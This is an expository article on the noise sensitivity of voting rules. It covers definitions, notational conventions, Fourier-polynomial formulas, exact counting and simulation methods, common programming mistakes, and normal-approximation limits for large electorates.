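# Noise Sensitivity of Social Choice Functions: How Likely Errors in Votes Are to Change the Decision

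## What noise sensitivity measures

A social choice function is a rule that turns many people's reports into one decision, as an election turns ballots into a winner. Its noise sensitivity is the probability that random errors in the reports change the decision. For example, suppose a council of three members decides a proposal by majority vote, and a faulty machine records each vote wrongly with probability 1%, independently of the other votes. If each member is as likely to favour the proposal as to oppose it, the recorded result differs from the true one about 1.49% of the time. The figure would be exactly 1% if one member decided for everybody, and 0.74% if the proposal needed all three votes to pass.

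Benjamini, Kalai and Schramm (2000) introduced noise sensitivity in *Noise Sensitivity of Boolean Functions And Applications to Percolation*. In *Three Puzzles on Mathematics, Computation, and Games*, Kalai (2018) dates the work to 1999 and recalls that they wanted to understand percolation, not elections. Percolation is a model from statistical physics in which each edge of a grid is open or closed at random, and the question is whether an open path crosses from one side to the other. Each edge corresponds to a vote, and whether a crossing exists corresponds to the result. This is why so many of the later papers are about "Boolean functions" (functions whose inputs and output each take two values) and hardly mention voters.

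### The definition

Each voter i, from 1 to n, has a true vote xᵢ, which is +1 for yes and −1 for no. The list x = (x₁, ..., xₙ) is called the type profile, a term from economics. In *Binary Mechanisms under Privacy-Preserving Noise* (Pourbabaee and Echenique, 2024), for example, a person's type is whether they value a public project highly or little. A two-option social choice function f, or rule, assigns one decision to each of the 2ⁿ possible profiles. Majority rule, for an odd number of voters, returns the sign of x₁ + ... + xₙ. A dictator rule returns xᵢ for one fixed voter i.

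Next come the errors. Each recorded vote yᵢ equals −xᵢ with probability δ and xᵢ otherwise, independently across voters. The number δ is the flip probability, and it lies between 0 and 1/2. Beyond 1/2 the record would be wrong more often than right, and, as Heilman (2020), in *Designing Stable Elections*, points out, corruption would then reverse the electorate's majority preference. The noise sensitivity of the rule is

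NS(δ) = P(f(x) ≠ f(y)).

This probability depends on how likely each true profile is. O'Donnell (2014), in *Social choice, computational complexity, Gaussian geometry, and Boolean functions*, makes what he calls the simplest possible assumption, that each voter independently chooses either option with probability 1/2, so all 2ⁿ profiles are equally likely. Social choice theorists call this impartial culture; the name used here is the uniform voting assumption. Real electorates do not vote like this, but nearly all the standard formulas depend on it. The assumption also makes x and y symmetric. If x is uniform, then so is y, and treating the record as the truth and the truth as the noisy copy changes no probability.

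So chance enters twice, in the true votes and in the errors, while the rule is fixed. NS(δ) averages over both, so it is not a fact about a particular election. In the three-member council, two of the eight possible profiles of true votes are unanimous. For those, the recorded majority is wrong only if at least two votes flip, which happens about 0.03% of the time. The other six profiles split two to one, and for those the chance of a wrong result is 1.97%. Weighting these chances by one quarter and three quarters gives the 1.49% above, though no single profile has that chance of error. By the symmetry just mentioned, a recorded two-to-one vote also has a 1.97% chance of giving the wrong result.

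Noise sensitivity can depend greatly on the distribution of the true votes and on where the errors enter. *Thoughts on Noise and Quantum Computation* describes an election in which every voter receives an independent private signal, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the votes depend on these signals in a way that makes the votes positively correlated. If x is the list of signals, small independent errors in it leave the outcome close to unpredictable. But if x is the list of votes, a reversal is extremely unlikely even when a random 40% of them are miscounted, because the correlation produces a wide gap between the candidates.

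### Noise stability and two conventions

Many authors work with noise stability instead, which is the average of f(x)f(y). With outputs coded as −1 and +1, this product is +1 when the true and recorded decisions agree and −1 when they differ. Its average is therefore (1 − NS) − NS, and

stability = 1 − 2NS(δ), or equivalently NS(δ) = 1/2 − stability/2.

The three-member majority has stability 0.970 at δ = 1%. Reducing a rule's noise sensitivity is the same as increasing its stability. Papers usually express stability in terms of the correlation ρ = 1 − 2δ, the average of xᵢyᵢ, rather than δ. *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (Mossel, 2020) gives the example of voting machines that record the opposite vote with probability 0.01, for which the correlation is 0.98.

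Authors define noise in different ways, and this is one of two differences of convention that cause most of the mistakes when people carry figures from one paper to another. Some flip each vote with probability δ, while others replace each vote with a fair coin toss with probability 2δ. These are the same process, because the coin matches the original vote half the time. The lecture notes *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) give both descriptions, either keeping a vote with probability ρ and otherwise randomising it, or flipping it with probability 1/2 − ρ/2. The same symbol can stand for either probability. Garban and Steif's *Noise Sensitivity of Boolean Functions and Percolation* uses ε for the probability of re-randomising a bit, whereas Benjamini and his co-authors use it for the probability of flipping one.

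| Work | Noise parameter | Flip probability δ | Value when δ = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benjamini and colleagues | ε, chance of a flip | ε | 0.01 |
| Kalai | t, chance of a miscount | t | 0.01 |
| O'Donnell | ρ, correlation | (1 − ρ)/2 | 0.98 |
| Heilman | ρ, chance of keeping the vote without a coin toss | (1 − ρ)/2 | 0.98 |
| Garban and Steif | ε, chance of a coin toss | ε/2 | 0.02 |

A reader who mistakes Garban and Steif's ε = 0.01 for a flip probability would expect the council to get 1.49% of its results wrong, but the correct figure at that noise level is 0.75%.

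The other convention concerns the output. Economists tend to code the decision as 1 (provide the public good) or 0 (do not), and the relation between stability and sensitivity then changes. Pourbabaee and Echenique derive it in one line. The square (f(x) − f(y))² is 1 when the decisions differ and 0 when they agree, so its average is NS(δ). Expand the square, use the fact that f² = f for a 0/1 quantity, and use the fact that x and y have the same distribution. What remains is

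NS(δ) = 2(E[f] − E[f(x)f(y)]),

where E stands for the average. For the three-member majority the average of f(x)f(y) is 0.493 under this coding, against 0.970 under the other. Both give 1.49% in their own formula. But 0.493 in the formula for −1/+1 outputs gives about 25%, which is wrong by a factor of seventeen and does not look absurd enough to catch the eye.

### One vote, many errors, and lies

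The influence of a voter is the probability, when all votes are uniformly random, that reversing that voter's vote and leaving the rest alone reverses the result. O'Donnell traces the idea to the geneticist Penrose and, independently, to the lawyer Banzhaf, who popularised it in social choice. In a dictatorship, the dictator has influence 1 and everybody else has influence 0. In a three-member majority vote, each voter has influence 1/2, since a vote decides the outcome exactly when the other two disagree.

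Heilman works out a less tidy case, the United Nations Security Council under its rules since 1965, where a resolution needs all five permanent members and at least four of the ten others. A permanent member's vote is decisive in 848 of the 16,384 ways the other fourteen can vote, and a non-permanent member's in 84. That makes the influences about 5.2% and 0.51%. (Heilman's own table shows half of each, because it divides by the 32,768 combinations of all fifteen votes.)

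Influence measures the effect of changing one chosen voter's vote, while noise sensitivity measures the effect of giving every vote a small probability of changing. When the expected number of errors nδ is far below one, usually at most one vote flips, and NS(δ) is close to δ times the sum of the influences. For the council, this estimate is 1% × 1.5 = 1.5%, and the exact value is 1.49%. With 10,001 voters under majority rule, O'Donnell's approximation √(2/(πn)) puts each influence at about 0.8%, so the influences add up to about 80 and the estimate for δ = 1% is 80%. But no rule can have a noise sensitivity above 50% at any δ up to 1/2. The estimate fails in this larger body because about a hundred errors occur together and many of them cancel.

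Influence and noise sensitivity can even move in opposite directions. *Searching for (sharp) thresholds in random structures* (2024) explains in voting terms that a rule is monotone if a voter who switches from 0 to 1 cannot move the outcome from 1 to 0. Almost every rule in actual use has this property. Benjamini and colleagues observe that, "quite paradoxically", among monotone rules that give all voters the same influence, a rule is least sensitive to noise when that influence is largest. Majority rule helps explain why. Under it, a single vote matters only when the margin is one vote, and then every voter on the winning side is decisive. The total influence is large, but it comes only from these near-ties. In most profiles, the margin is too wide for a few scattered errors to change the outcome.

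Noise also differs from strategic voting. The errors here don't depend on what a voter wants or how close the vote is, whereas a strategic voter misreports to get a better result. In Pourbabaee and Echenique's model, people report truthfully, and flips are then added deliberately to protect their privacy. With two options and a monotone rule, voters have no reason to misreport, because voting for the option they like less can never help the one they prefer. But by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Mossel states in his notes, any rule under which at least three alternatives can win is open to manipulation unless it is a dictatorship.

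A low noise sensitivity is evidence that a voting rule withstands accidental errors by machines and clerks, but only weak evidence that it withstands deliberate tampering. Under three-member majority, random errors at δ = 1% overturn the decision in 1.49% of cases. An adversary who sees the ballots and may change one of them can overturn it in every split vote, and split votes make up three quarters of all profiles.

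### What to compare the number with

A rule that ignores the votes and always returns the same decision has a noise sensitivity of zero, the lowest possible, but is useless as a voting rule. O'Donnell and Heilman exclude it by considering only balanced rules, under which both outcomes are equally likely when votes are uniformly random. O'Donnell calls these rules "unbiased" and distinguishes this property from the stronger one of neutrality, under which reversing every vote always reverses the result. Kalai calls a rule "balanced" if the probability of a yes is anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, and "strongly balanced" if it is exactly one half.

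Many real rules are not balanced, since constitutions and company statutes are full of supermajorities and vetoes. For these a baseline helps. Suppose a rule returns yes with probability p under uniform votes. If the recorded votes had nothing whatever to do with the true ones, the two decisions would be independent, and they would differ with probability

2p(1 − p).

The baseline is 50% for a balanced rule and falls towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1. NS(δ) never exceeds it for any flip probability δ up to 1/2. This is because the true and recorded profiles can be treated as independent noisy copies of a hidden profile, both made with the same flip probability, chosen to reproduce the original noise. Given the hidden profile, each decision is yes with some probability q, and both are yes with probability q². Since q averages to p over the hidden profiles, q² averages to at least p². The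 formula for 0/1 outputs then gives NS(δ) ≤ 2(p − p²), which is the baseline.

Relative to its baseline, the unanimity rule from the opening example is slightly less robust than majority rule, even though its noise sensitivity is half as large (0.74% compared with 1.49%). The unanimity rule returns yes in only one profile out of eight, so its baseline is 21.9%, while the baseline for majority rule is 50%. Noise sensitivity is therefore 3.4% of the baseline for the unanimity rule and 3.0% for majority rule.

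The Security Council is a more extreme example. If all fifteen members voted yes or no by coin toss, a resolution would pass 2.6% of the time, and the baseline would be 5.0%. At δ = 1% the noise sensitivity is 0.30%, a fifth of the three-member council's. Yet a resolution with enough votes to pass would be recorded as failing 5.8% of the time, mostly because misrecording one permanent member's vote is enough to defeat it. The 0.30% figure measures how often decisions change, but not how reliably the result reflects the members' votes. To judge that, one should either measure each rule against its own baseline or compare only rules with the same p.

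## Calculating it for a given rule, exactly or by simulation

The figures so far for the three-member council and the Security Council come from listing cases and adding up their probabilities. This works for any small committee, and for much larger bodies if the rule depends only on the number of yes votes. A second method rewrites the rule as a polynomial in the votes, which gives NS(δ) for every flip probability at once and shows where the sensitivity comes from. It requires the rule's decision on every profile, so it is limited to about 25 voters unless the rule has a convenient formula. For larger or more irregular rules, simulation gives an estimate with a known margin of error. Most of the examples below use δ = 0.1, which is unrealistically high for a voting machine but makes the differences between rules easier to see.

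### Counting

Three voters have 8 possible true profiles, and errors can turn each into any of 8 recorded ones, so there are 64 combinations. Under majority rule the true and recorded decisions differ in 32 of them: 12 in which one vote flipped, 12 in which two did, and 8 in which all three did. A combination with d flips has probability δᵈ(1 − δ)³⁻ᵈ/8. Adding these up gives

NS(δ) = [12δ(1 − δ)² + 12δ²(1 − δ) + 8δ³] / 8,

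which is 0.136 at δ = 0.1.

Since x and y are interchangeable under uniform voting, errors turn a yes into a no exactly as often as they turn a no into a yes, so only one of these probabilities has to be calculated. As Rubinfeld and Vasilyan (2019) observe in *Approximating the noise sensitivity of a monotone Boolean function*, NS(δ) is twice the probability that the true decision is yes and the recorded one is no. Unanimity of three returns yes on only one of the eight profiles, and the decision stays yes only if no vote flips. At δ = 0.1, its noise sensitivity is therefore 2 × 1/8 × (1 − 0.9³) ≈ 0.068.

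The number of combinations is 4ⁿ, which is already about a billion for the fifteen members of the Security Council. But if a rule depends only on the number k of yes votes, it doesn't matter which votes flip, only how many flip in each direction. Let A be the number of yes votes that errors turn into no, and B the number of no votes that they turn into yes. A is a binomial count with k trials and B is an independent one with n − k trials, both with probability δ. The recorded number of yes votes is k − A + B, and

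NS(δ) = Σₖ [C(n, k)/2ⁿ] × P(the decision at k − A + B differs from the decision at k),

where C(n, k) is the number of profiles with k yes votes.

Suppose a five-member committee decides by majority, its true vote is three to two in favour, and each vote independently has a 0.1 probability of being flipped. The recorded result is no if more yes votes than no votes flip. With probability 0.81 neither no vote flips, so at least one yes vote must flip to change the result (probability 0.271). With probability 0.18 one no vote flips, so at least two yes votes must flip (0.028). With probability 0.01 both no votes flip, so all three yes votes must flip (0.001). Multiplying the probabilities in each case and adding the products gives a 0.225 probability that the result changes. The same calculation for the other splits gives this table, which applies whichever side loses.

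| True vote | Share of profiles | Chance of a wrong result at δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 1/16 | 0.9% |
| 4–1 | 5/16 | 4.7% |
| 3–2 | 10/16 | 22.5% |

The weighted average is 15.6%, and nine tenths of it comes from the three-to-two votes. The five-member committee is thus more sensitive than the three-member one, whose figure is 13.6%. Sensitivity keeps rising with more members, towards a limit of about 20% that the next section derives.

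For 101 voters there are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ profiles, but the sum has only 182,104 terms, which a computer can add up immediately. The method also works for rules that treat a few groups differently. For the Security Council, yes votes must be counted separately among the five permanent members and the other ten, so there are four binomial counts instead of two.

### Writing the rule as a polynomial

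Feys (2015), in *Fourier Analysis for Social Choice*, and O'Donnell (2008), in *Some Topics in Analysis of Boolean Functions*, both build the polynomial by interpolation. For each profile, write down a product that equals 1 on that profile and 0 on all the others. For the profile yes, yes, no it is

[(1 + x₁)/2] × [(1 + x₂)/2] × [(1 − x₃)/2].

Multiply each product by the rule's decision on its profile, +1 or −1, and add them all up. For majority of three most of the terms cancel, leaving

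f(x) = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)/2 − x₁x₂x₃/2.

Every two-option rule has exactly one such polynomial in which no vote appears squared. Each term multiplies the votes of some set S of voters, and its coefficient, written f̂(S), is a Fourier coefficient of the rule. This coefficient equals the average, over all profiles, of f(x) times the product of the votes in S. In a majority of three, a given voter is on the winning side in six of the eight profiles, so the coefficient of that vote is (6 − 2)/8 = 1/2.

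Stability is the average of f(x)f(y), so the next step is to multiply the polynomial in x by the same polynomial in y. This produces a sum of terms of the form f̂(S)f̂(T) × (votes of S in x) × (votes of T in y), with one term for every pair of sets. If S and T differ, some voter belongs to only one of them. That voter's vote enters the term once, as a fair coin toss independent of everything else in it, so the term averages to zero. If S and T are the same set, the term contains xᵢyᵢ for each voter i in it. Each of these has average ρ = 1 − 2δ, and they are independent, so their product has average ρ to the power of the number of voters in S, written |S|. What remains is

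stability = Σ ρ^|S| f̂(S)².

With no noise, ρ is 1 and the stability of a rule with outputs −1 and +1 is also 1, so the squares f̂(S)² must add up to 1. They act as weights, and Minzer (2021), in the lecture notes *18.218 Topics in Combinatorics Spring 2021*, uses this to rewrite the formula as

NS(δ) = ½ Σ (1 − (1 − 2δ)^|S|) f̂(S)².

Majority of three has four nonzero coefficients, each of size 1/2. So its weight is 3/4 on single votes and 1/4 on the product of all three, and its stability is 3ρ/4 + ρ³/4. At δ = 0.1, ρ is 0.8 and the stability is 0.600 + 0.128 = 0.728. The noise sensitivity is (1 − 0.728)/2 = 0.136, as before.

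Feys derives the stability formula by first finding the average of f(y) for a fixed true profile x. The polynomial for this average is the rule's own with each coefficient multiplied by ρ^|S|, and it gives the risk of a wrong result for each profile as well as the average risk over all profiles. For majority of three at δ = 0.1, it is 0.4(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − 0.256x₁x₂x₃. This equals 0.944 on a unanimous yes, so the chance of a wrong result is (1 − 0.944)/2 = 2.8%. On a two-to-one vote, the chance is 17.2%.

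Terms that multiply many votes lose their correlation fastest because a product of votes changes sign whenever an odd number of those votes flip. At δ = 0.1, the sign changes 10% of the time for one vote, 18% for two, 24.4% for three, and 44.6% for ten. For twenty votes it changes 49.4% of the time, so the recorded product is almost uncorrelated with the true one. A rule's noise sensitivity is the average of these probabilities over all its terms, weighted by f̂(S)².

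The large sets may still matter together. Feys warns that although each high-order term contributes little to stability, there are very many of them. A hundred voters form 100 sets of one voter but about 17 trillion sets of ten, so the weight may be spread over terms that are individually tiny.

The coefficients also give each voter's influence, which is the sum of f̂(S)² over all sets S that contain the voter. For a monotone rule, this equals the coefficient of that voter's own vote. Because 1 − (1 − 2δ)^|S| is never more than 2δ|S|, NS(δ) is at most δ times the sum of the influences. The small-δ estimate from the previous section is therefore an upper bound at every flip probability, though often a poor one. For majority of three at δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.15.

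The calculation is manageable for a medium-sized committee. For n voters, a standard algorithm called the fast Walsh–Hadamard transform finds all the coefficients in n × 2ⁿ additions and subtractions. For 20 voters that is about 21 million steps, whereas listing every pair of profiles takes about a trillion.

### Four rules for three voters

The table compares majority of three with one voter deciding, with unanimity, and with parity, under which the decision is the product x₁x₂x₃. Nobody would use parity to run an election, since any single vote always reverses the result, but it shows how sensitive a rule for three voters can be. For n voters its noise sensitivity is ½(1 − (1 − 2δ)ⁿ). Unanimity has the polynomial

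f(x) = −3/4 + (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)/4 + (x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃)/4 + x₁x₂x₃/4.

Feys gives the same polynomial but uses −1 for "true", so it describes the rule that one supporter is enough. The two rules have the same noise sensitivity because they differ only in the names of the options.

| Rule | Weight on the constant | On single votes | On pairs | On the triple | NS at δ = 0.1 | Baseline 2p(1 − p) | NS as a share of baseline |
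|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One voter decides | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.500 | 20.0% |
| Majority | 0 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0.136 | 0.500 | 27.2% |
| Parity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.244 | 0.500 | 48.8% |
| Unanimity | 9/16 | 3/16 | 3/16 | 1/16 | 0.068 | 0.219 | 31.0% |

Unanimity has by far the lowest noise sensitivity of the four, but more than half of its weight is on the constant term, which noise does not affect. As Minzer notes, the baseline equals half the variance of the rule, which is half the weight on everything except the constant. Dividing noise sensitivity by this baseline removes the constant from the comparison, and unanimity is then worse than majority, as it was at δ = 1%. Most of unanimity's remaining weight is split equally between single votes and pairs, whereas majority has three quarters of its weight on single votes.

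The two kinds of error show the same thing more concretely. Under unanimity, noise at δ = 0.1 turns 27.1% of true yes decisions into no, but only 3.9% of true no decisions into yes. Under majority rule both figures are 13.6%. Unanimity looks robust mainly because it nearly always returns no, and it goes on returning no when the votes contain errors. (That one voter deciding beats both is no accident, and a later section explains why no balanced rule can do better.)

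### Simulation and its precision

To simulate, draw a true profile x by tossing n fair coins. Copy it, flip each vote in the copy with probability δ, and apply the rule to both. Repeat with a fresh x each time. The share of m pairs on which the two decisions differ is an estimate of NS(δ), and its standard error is

√(NS(1 − NS)/m).

For majority of three at δ = 0.1, 10,000 pairs give a standard error of 0.0034, so about 95% of such runs produce an estimate between 0.129 and 0.143. The standard error formula does not include the number of voters, so a larger electorate does not by itself require more pairs, although each pair takes longer to draw.

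What does require more pairs is a small noise sensitivity, at least for anyone who cares about relative precision. For the standard error to be a fraction r of the quantity itself, one needs

m = (1 − NS)/(NS × r²).

With r = 1%, majority of three at δ = 0.1 needs about 63,500 pairs. The Security Council at δ = 1% needs 3.3 million, because its noise sensitivity is only 0.30%. Nearly all of those pairs are wasted, since a resolution fails in 97% of random profiles and almost always fails again in the noisy copy.

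The remedy, when it is easy to do, is to sample only profiles on which the rule returns yes. For the Security Council, we can set all five permanent members to yes and redraw the other ten votes until at least four are in favour. The probability of a yes is exactly 848/32,768, so we only need to estimate the probability that noise defeats a resolution that should have passed, which is 5.8%. Doubling the product of these two probabilities gives NS(δ). The same 1% relative precision now takes about 162,000 pairs, a twentieth of the earlier number. *Sublinear-query relative-error testing of halfspaces* (2026) uses the same idea for normally distributed inputs. It estimates noise sensitivity divided by the probability of a yes to within ±κ, using on the order of 1/κ² samples.

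Sampling can also estimate the Fourier coefficient of a single set S of voters, by averaging f(x) times the product of the votes in S over random profiles. According to *Junta Distance Approximation with Sub-Exponential Queries* (2021), keeping the error to at most ε with failure probability at most η takes on the order of (1/ε²) × log(1/η) profiles. This number also doesn't depend on n, and the method is a practical way to estimate one voter's influence under a monotone rule. It is impractical for computing NS(δ), because there are 2ⁿ coefficients to estimate.

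To compare two rules, it is usually better to test both on the same pairs. Let a be the probability that noise changes only the first rule's decision, and b the probability that it changes only the second's. The estimated difference between the two noise sensitivities from m shared pairs has variance (a + b − (a − b)²)/m. If the first rule is majority of three and the second lets one of those three voters decide alone, then at δ = 0.1, a is 0.0855 and b is 0.0495. Estimating the difference with a standard error of 0.001 takes about 134,000 shared pairs, or about 208,000 pairs for each rule if they are sampled separately.

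The gain is much larger for rules that are nearly alike. If two rules disagree on 1% of profiles, one rule's decision can change without the other's on at most 2% of pairs, so the variance is at most 0.02/m. For two such rules with a noise sensitivity near 0.136, separate samples give a variance of about 0.235/m, nearly twelve times that bound. But for majority against unanimity, sharing pairs is slightly worse than using separate ones (0.185/m against 0.181/m). Majority changes mostly on split votes, and unanimity changes only when the true or recorded vote is unanimous, so the two seldom change together. A small trial on shared pairs gives estimates of both a and b, which show whether sharing helps for the two rules being compared.

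### A faster method for monotone rules

Plain simulation needs on the order of 1/(NS × ε²) pairs for a relative error of ε. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan ask whether choosing profiles more cleverly could reduce the number of queries, meaning the number of times one has to apply the rule to a profile. They prove that for arbitrary rules, no method improves on plain simulation by more than a constant factor, at least when ε is a small constant. Their proof uses rules that return yes on a random set of profiles. The noise sensitivity of such a rule is roughly proportional to its share of yes profiles, which can be estimated only by finding some of them.

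For monotone rules they give an algorithm that needs fewer queries when errors are very rare. It works as follows.

1. Split the noise into two phases. First go through the true yes votes in random order and turn each into a no with probability δ. Then turn each of the true no votes into a yes with probability δ. The final profile has the same distribution as the usual noisy copy.

2. If the decision goes from yes to no overall, it must already have done so by the end of the first phase, because the second phase only adds yes votes, which cannot undo a yes. So NS(δ) = 2 × p₁ × p₂. Here p₁ is the probability that the first phase turns a yes into a no, and p₂ is the probability that the second phase then fails to restore the yes.

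3. Estimate the sum of the influences, I, and set p₁ = δI/2. This is accurate because the first phase is short. There are 2ⁿ⁻¹ × I pairs of neighbouring profiles (profiles that differ in one vote) on which the decision differs. The first phase crosses almost every one of these pairs with nearly the same probability, δ/2ⁿ, and it can cross at most one of them. To estimate I the algorithm borrows an earlier method by Ron, Rubinfeld, Safra and Weinstein, which takes about √n/I queries where plain sampling takes n/I.

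4. Find a random pair of neighbouring profiles on which the decision differs. Start from a random profile and turn a fixed number of yes votes into noes, one at a time. If the decision is the same at the end, start again. If it has changed, locate the vote that changed it by binary search, checking the decision halfway along the path, then halfway along the remaining part, and so on.

5. Build a random first phase that passes through this pair, then a random second phase. The difficulty is that long first phases are more likely to cross such a pair, so the algorithm has to draw the length from a suitably skewed distribution. It does this by generating trial phases and rejecting those that miss, which requires no queries.

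6. Check whether the rule returns yes at the start and no at the end. Repeat steps 4 to 6 until this has happened a set number of times, proportional to 1/ε². The share of attempts that succeed is the estimate of p₂. Multiply it by 2p₁.

The expected number of queries is on the order of

√n × δ × (log n)^1.5 / (NS × ε³),

and the result is within a factor of 1 ± ε of the truth with probability at least 2/3. The theorem requires δ to lie between 1/n and 1/(√n log n), and the noise sensitivity must not be smaller than some fixed power of 1/n. The gain over plain simulation is greatest at δ = 1/n, about a factor of √n if one ignores constants and logarithms.

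The matching lower bound is that any algorithm that estimates the noise sensitivity of monotone rules, even to within a constant factor, needs at least about min(1, δ√n)/(NS × n^ξ) queries, where ξ can be any positive constant. The proof constructs two kinds of rule that are hard to tell apart, although the second is far more sensitive to noise. The first returns yes only if the yes votes exceed half the electorate by a large margin, which rarely happens. The second also returns yes if any one of a long list of randomly chosen coalitions, each of about √n voters, is unanimously in favour. Above the threshold both rules return yes, so queries there can't distinguish them. Below it, a coalition is unanimously in favour on so few profiles that an algorithm needs a great many queries to find one.

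So the algorithm is close to the best possible in its dependence on n, and for δ above 1/(√n log n) plain simulation is close to the best possible too. In practice, plain simulation is nearly always the one to use. With a million voters, the theorem covers flip probabilities that produce between one and about seventy errors in the whole electorate, whereas a 1% error rate produces ten thousand. Even at one expected error and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about half as many queries as plain simulation needs, and that ignores the constants, which are enormous. The number of votes to change in step 4 is ε√(n/log n) divided by more than 12,000, which at ε = 0.1 is less than one vote unless the electorate exceeds 400 billion. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan chose these constants to make the proof work, and a programmer could try a longer walk but would lose the guarantee. The lower bounds are the more useful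 half of the paper for someone assessing an actual rule, because they show that there is little point in looking for a much faster method.

### Mistakes and how to catch them

The most common mistake is to replace each vote with a coin toss with probability δ, instead of flipping it with probability δ. Testing the program on the rule where one fixed voter decides will catch this, because the correct answer for that rule is δ. A result of δ/2 means the program is redrawing votes, and 2δ(1 − δ) means it has added noise to both copies of the votes.

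Ties are a problem when the number of voters is even. Feys leaves the sign of zero undefined, but a program has to return a value for a tie, and the choice matters a lot in a small body. Here is a committee of two that decides by majority, at δ = 0.1.

| What happens in a tie | Share of pairs on which the result differs |
|---|---|
| The proposal fails | 0.095 |
| The first member decides | 0.100 |
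| The program returns 0 as a third result | 0.185 |
| A fresh coin toss for each count | 0.300 |

The first two are legitimate rules. The third is usually an accident, since the sign function in most programming languages returns 0 for 0. The average of f(x)² reveals the mistake, because it is 1/2 here but must be exactly 1 for a rule with outputs −1 and +1. The last row mixes the randomness of the tie-break with that of the errors. Setting δ to 0 reveals this problem, because the result should then never differ, but with fresh coin tosses it differs a quarter of the time.

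A third mistake is to draw one true profile and make all the noisy copies from it. For majority of three, the answer is then 0.028 if the profile happened to be unanimous and 0.172 if it was not, rather than the correct 0.136. Making more copies shrinks the reported standard error, which makes the result more misleading. Rerunning the program with different random seeds reveals the problem, because the results differ by far more than the standard error allows.

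Reusing each profile for many noisy copies can make a simulation seem more precise than it is, and this error is hard to spot. With 100 profiles and 100 noisy copies of each, the average is right, but the true standard error is 0.0071, about twice what the formula for 10,000 independent pairs gives. Computing one average per profile and taking the standard error from the spread of those 100 averages corrects the error.

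The natural check on the polynomial method is that the squared coefficients add up to 1. This catches a missing term or a coefficient of the wrong size, but not a wrong sign. For example, O'Donnell's 2008 article gives the correct polynomial for majority of three, but the list of coefficients just below it has +1/2 for the triple product instead of −1/2. The squares still add up to 1, and the noise sensitivity still comes out right. But on a unanimous yes the polynomial with the wrong sign equals 2, which is not a valid decision, so it is worth evaluating the polynomial on a few profiles as well.

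## Approximating it for large electorates

For a majority vote among a million people, the binomial sum in the previous section would have about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ terms. Such electorates are still easier to handle than medium-sized ones, because when many people vote independently, the margin closely follows the normal distribution (the bell curve), and noise sensitivity has a short formula for normal variables.

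### Majority rule

Let S be the true margin, x₁ + ... + xₙ, and S′ the recorded margin, y₁ + ... + yₙ. Both have mean zero and standard deviation √n. Each true vote has correlation ρ = 1 − 2δ with its recorded version, and different voters are independent, so the two margins also have correlation ρ. For large n, by the central limit theorem, S/√n and S′/√n behave like two standard normal variables with that correlation. Majority rule gives a wrong result when their signs differ.

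Peres, in *Noise Stability of Weighted Majority*, finds the probability of this by a rotation. Take a random point in the plane whose coordinates are two independent standard normal variables, and let the first coordinate stand for the true margin. Rotate the point about the origin by the angle θ whose cosine is ρ. The new first coordinate is again a standard normal variable and has correlation ρ with the old one, so it can stand for the recorded margin. The original point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The rotation therefore carries it across the vertical axis, which reverses the sign of the first coordinate, with probability θ/π. This is Sheppard's formula, published in 1899, and it gives

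NS(δ) → arccos(1 − 2δ)/π

as the number of voters grows. At δ = 1% the angle is about 11.5 degrees, and 11.5/180 is 6.4%.

| Flip probability δ | 101 voters | Limit for large electorates | (2/π)√δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.77% | 2.01% | 2.01% |
| 1% | 5.4% | 6.38% | 6.37% |
| 5% | 14.0% | 14.4% | 14.2% |
| 10% | 20.3% | 20.5% | 20.1% |

The last column gives a simpler approximation, (2/π)√δ, which is close to the limit when δ is small because arccos(1 − 2δ) equals 2 arcsin √δ. Cutting the machines' error rate by a factor of 10 therefore cuts the share of wrong results by a factor of only about 3.2, compared with 10 under a rule where one voter decides.

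The square root arises because errors in opposite directions cancel. With a million voters and δ = 1%, about 10,000 votes flip. Each flip moves the margin by two votes, up or down about equally often, so the total shift has a standard deviation of only 2 × √10,000 = 200 votes and an average size of about 160. The true margin has a standard deviation of 1,000 votes, so the probability near a tie is about 0.04% per vote of margin. Multiplying 160 by 0.04% gives a 6.4% chance that the errors change the outcome. With a hundred times as many voters, both the shift and the typical margin would be ten times as large, so the result would be the same.

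Finite majorities lie below the limit, as the column for 101 voters shows. The polynomial from the previous section gives one explanation. Biswas and Sarkar (2022), in *On The "Majority is Least Stable" Conjecture*, recall that majority's weight on single votes falls steadily towards 2/π (about 0.637) as voters are added. This weight is 0.75 for three voters and 0.703 for five. The rest is on products of three or more votes, which lose their correlation faster.

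How large does an electorate have to be? O'Donnell bounds the error in stability by a constant times 1/√n, but for odd n the approximation is better than that. The next term in the normal expansion puts the true noise sensitivity below the limit by about

(1 − 2δ) / (4πn√(δ(1 − δ))).

For small δ, this gap is a fraction 1/(8nδ) of the limit, so the formula's accuracy depends on the expected number of errors, nδ. The formula is about 1% too high, in relative terms, with ten expected errors and about 0.1% too high with a hundred. With one expected error (101 voters at δ = 1%), the gap is 15%. Below that, the square root no longer describes the behavior, and the estimate from the sum of the influences, here roughly δ√(2n/π), applies instead.

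### Thresholds other than half

Suppose that a rule says yes when the sum of the votes reaches some level other than zero, and that under uniform voting it says yes with probability α. Let t = Φ⁻¹(α), the number that a standard normal variable stays below with probability α. Let Φρ(t, t) be the probability that two standard normal variables with correlation ρ both stay below t. By the symmetry of the normal distribution, this is also the limiting probability that the true and the recorded votes both reach the required level. Mossel writes it as J with subscript ρ. Putting it into the formula for 0/1 outputs gives

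NS(δ) → 2(α − Φρ(t, t)).

Most statistical software can evaluate Φρ. For α = 1/2, t is zero and the expression reduces to Sheppard's formula. For other values of α and small δ, the result is close to e^(−t²/2) times the figure for majority rule. The table gives values at δ = 1%, and the second column shows the share of a million voters who must vote yes.

| Chance of a yes, α | Share of yes votes needed | NS at δ = 1% | NS as a share of baseline 2α(1 − α) | Chance that errors defeat a true yes |
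|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 6.4% | 12.8% | 6.4% |
| 25% | 50.03% | 5.1% | 13.5% | 10.2% |
| 10% | 50.06% | 2.8% | 15.5% | 14.0% |
| 1% | 50.12% | 0.42% | 21% | 21% |

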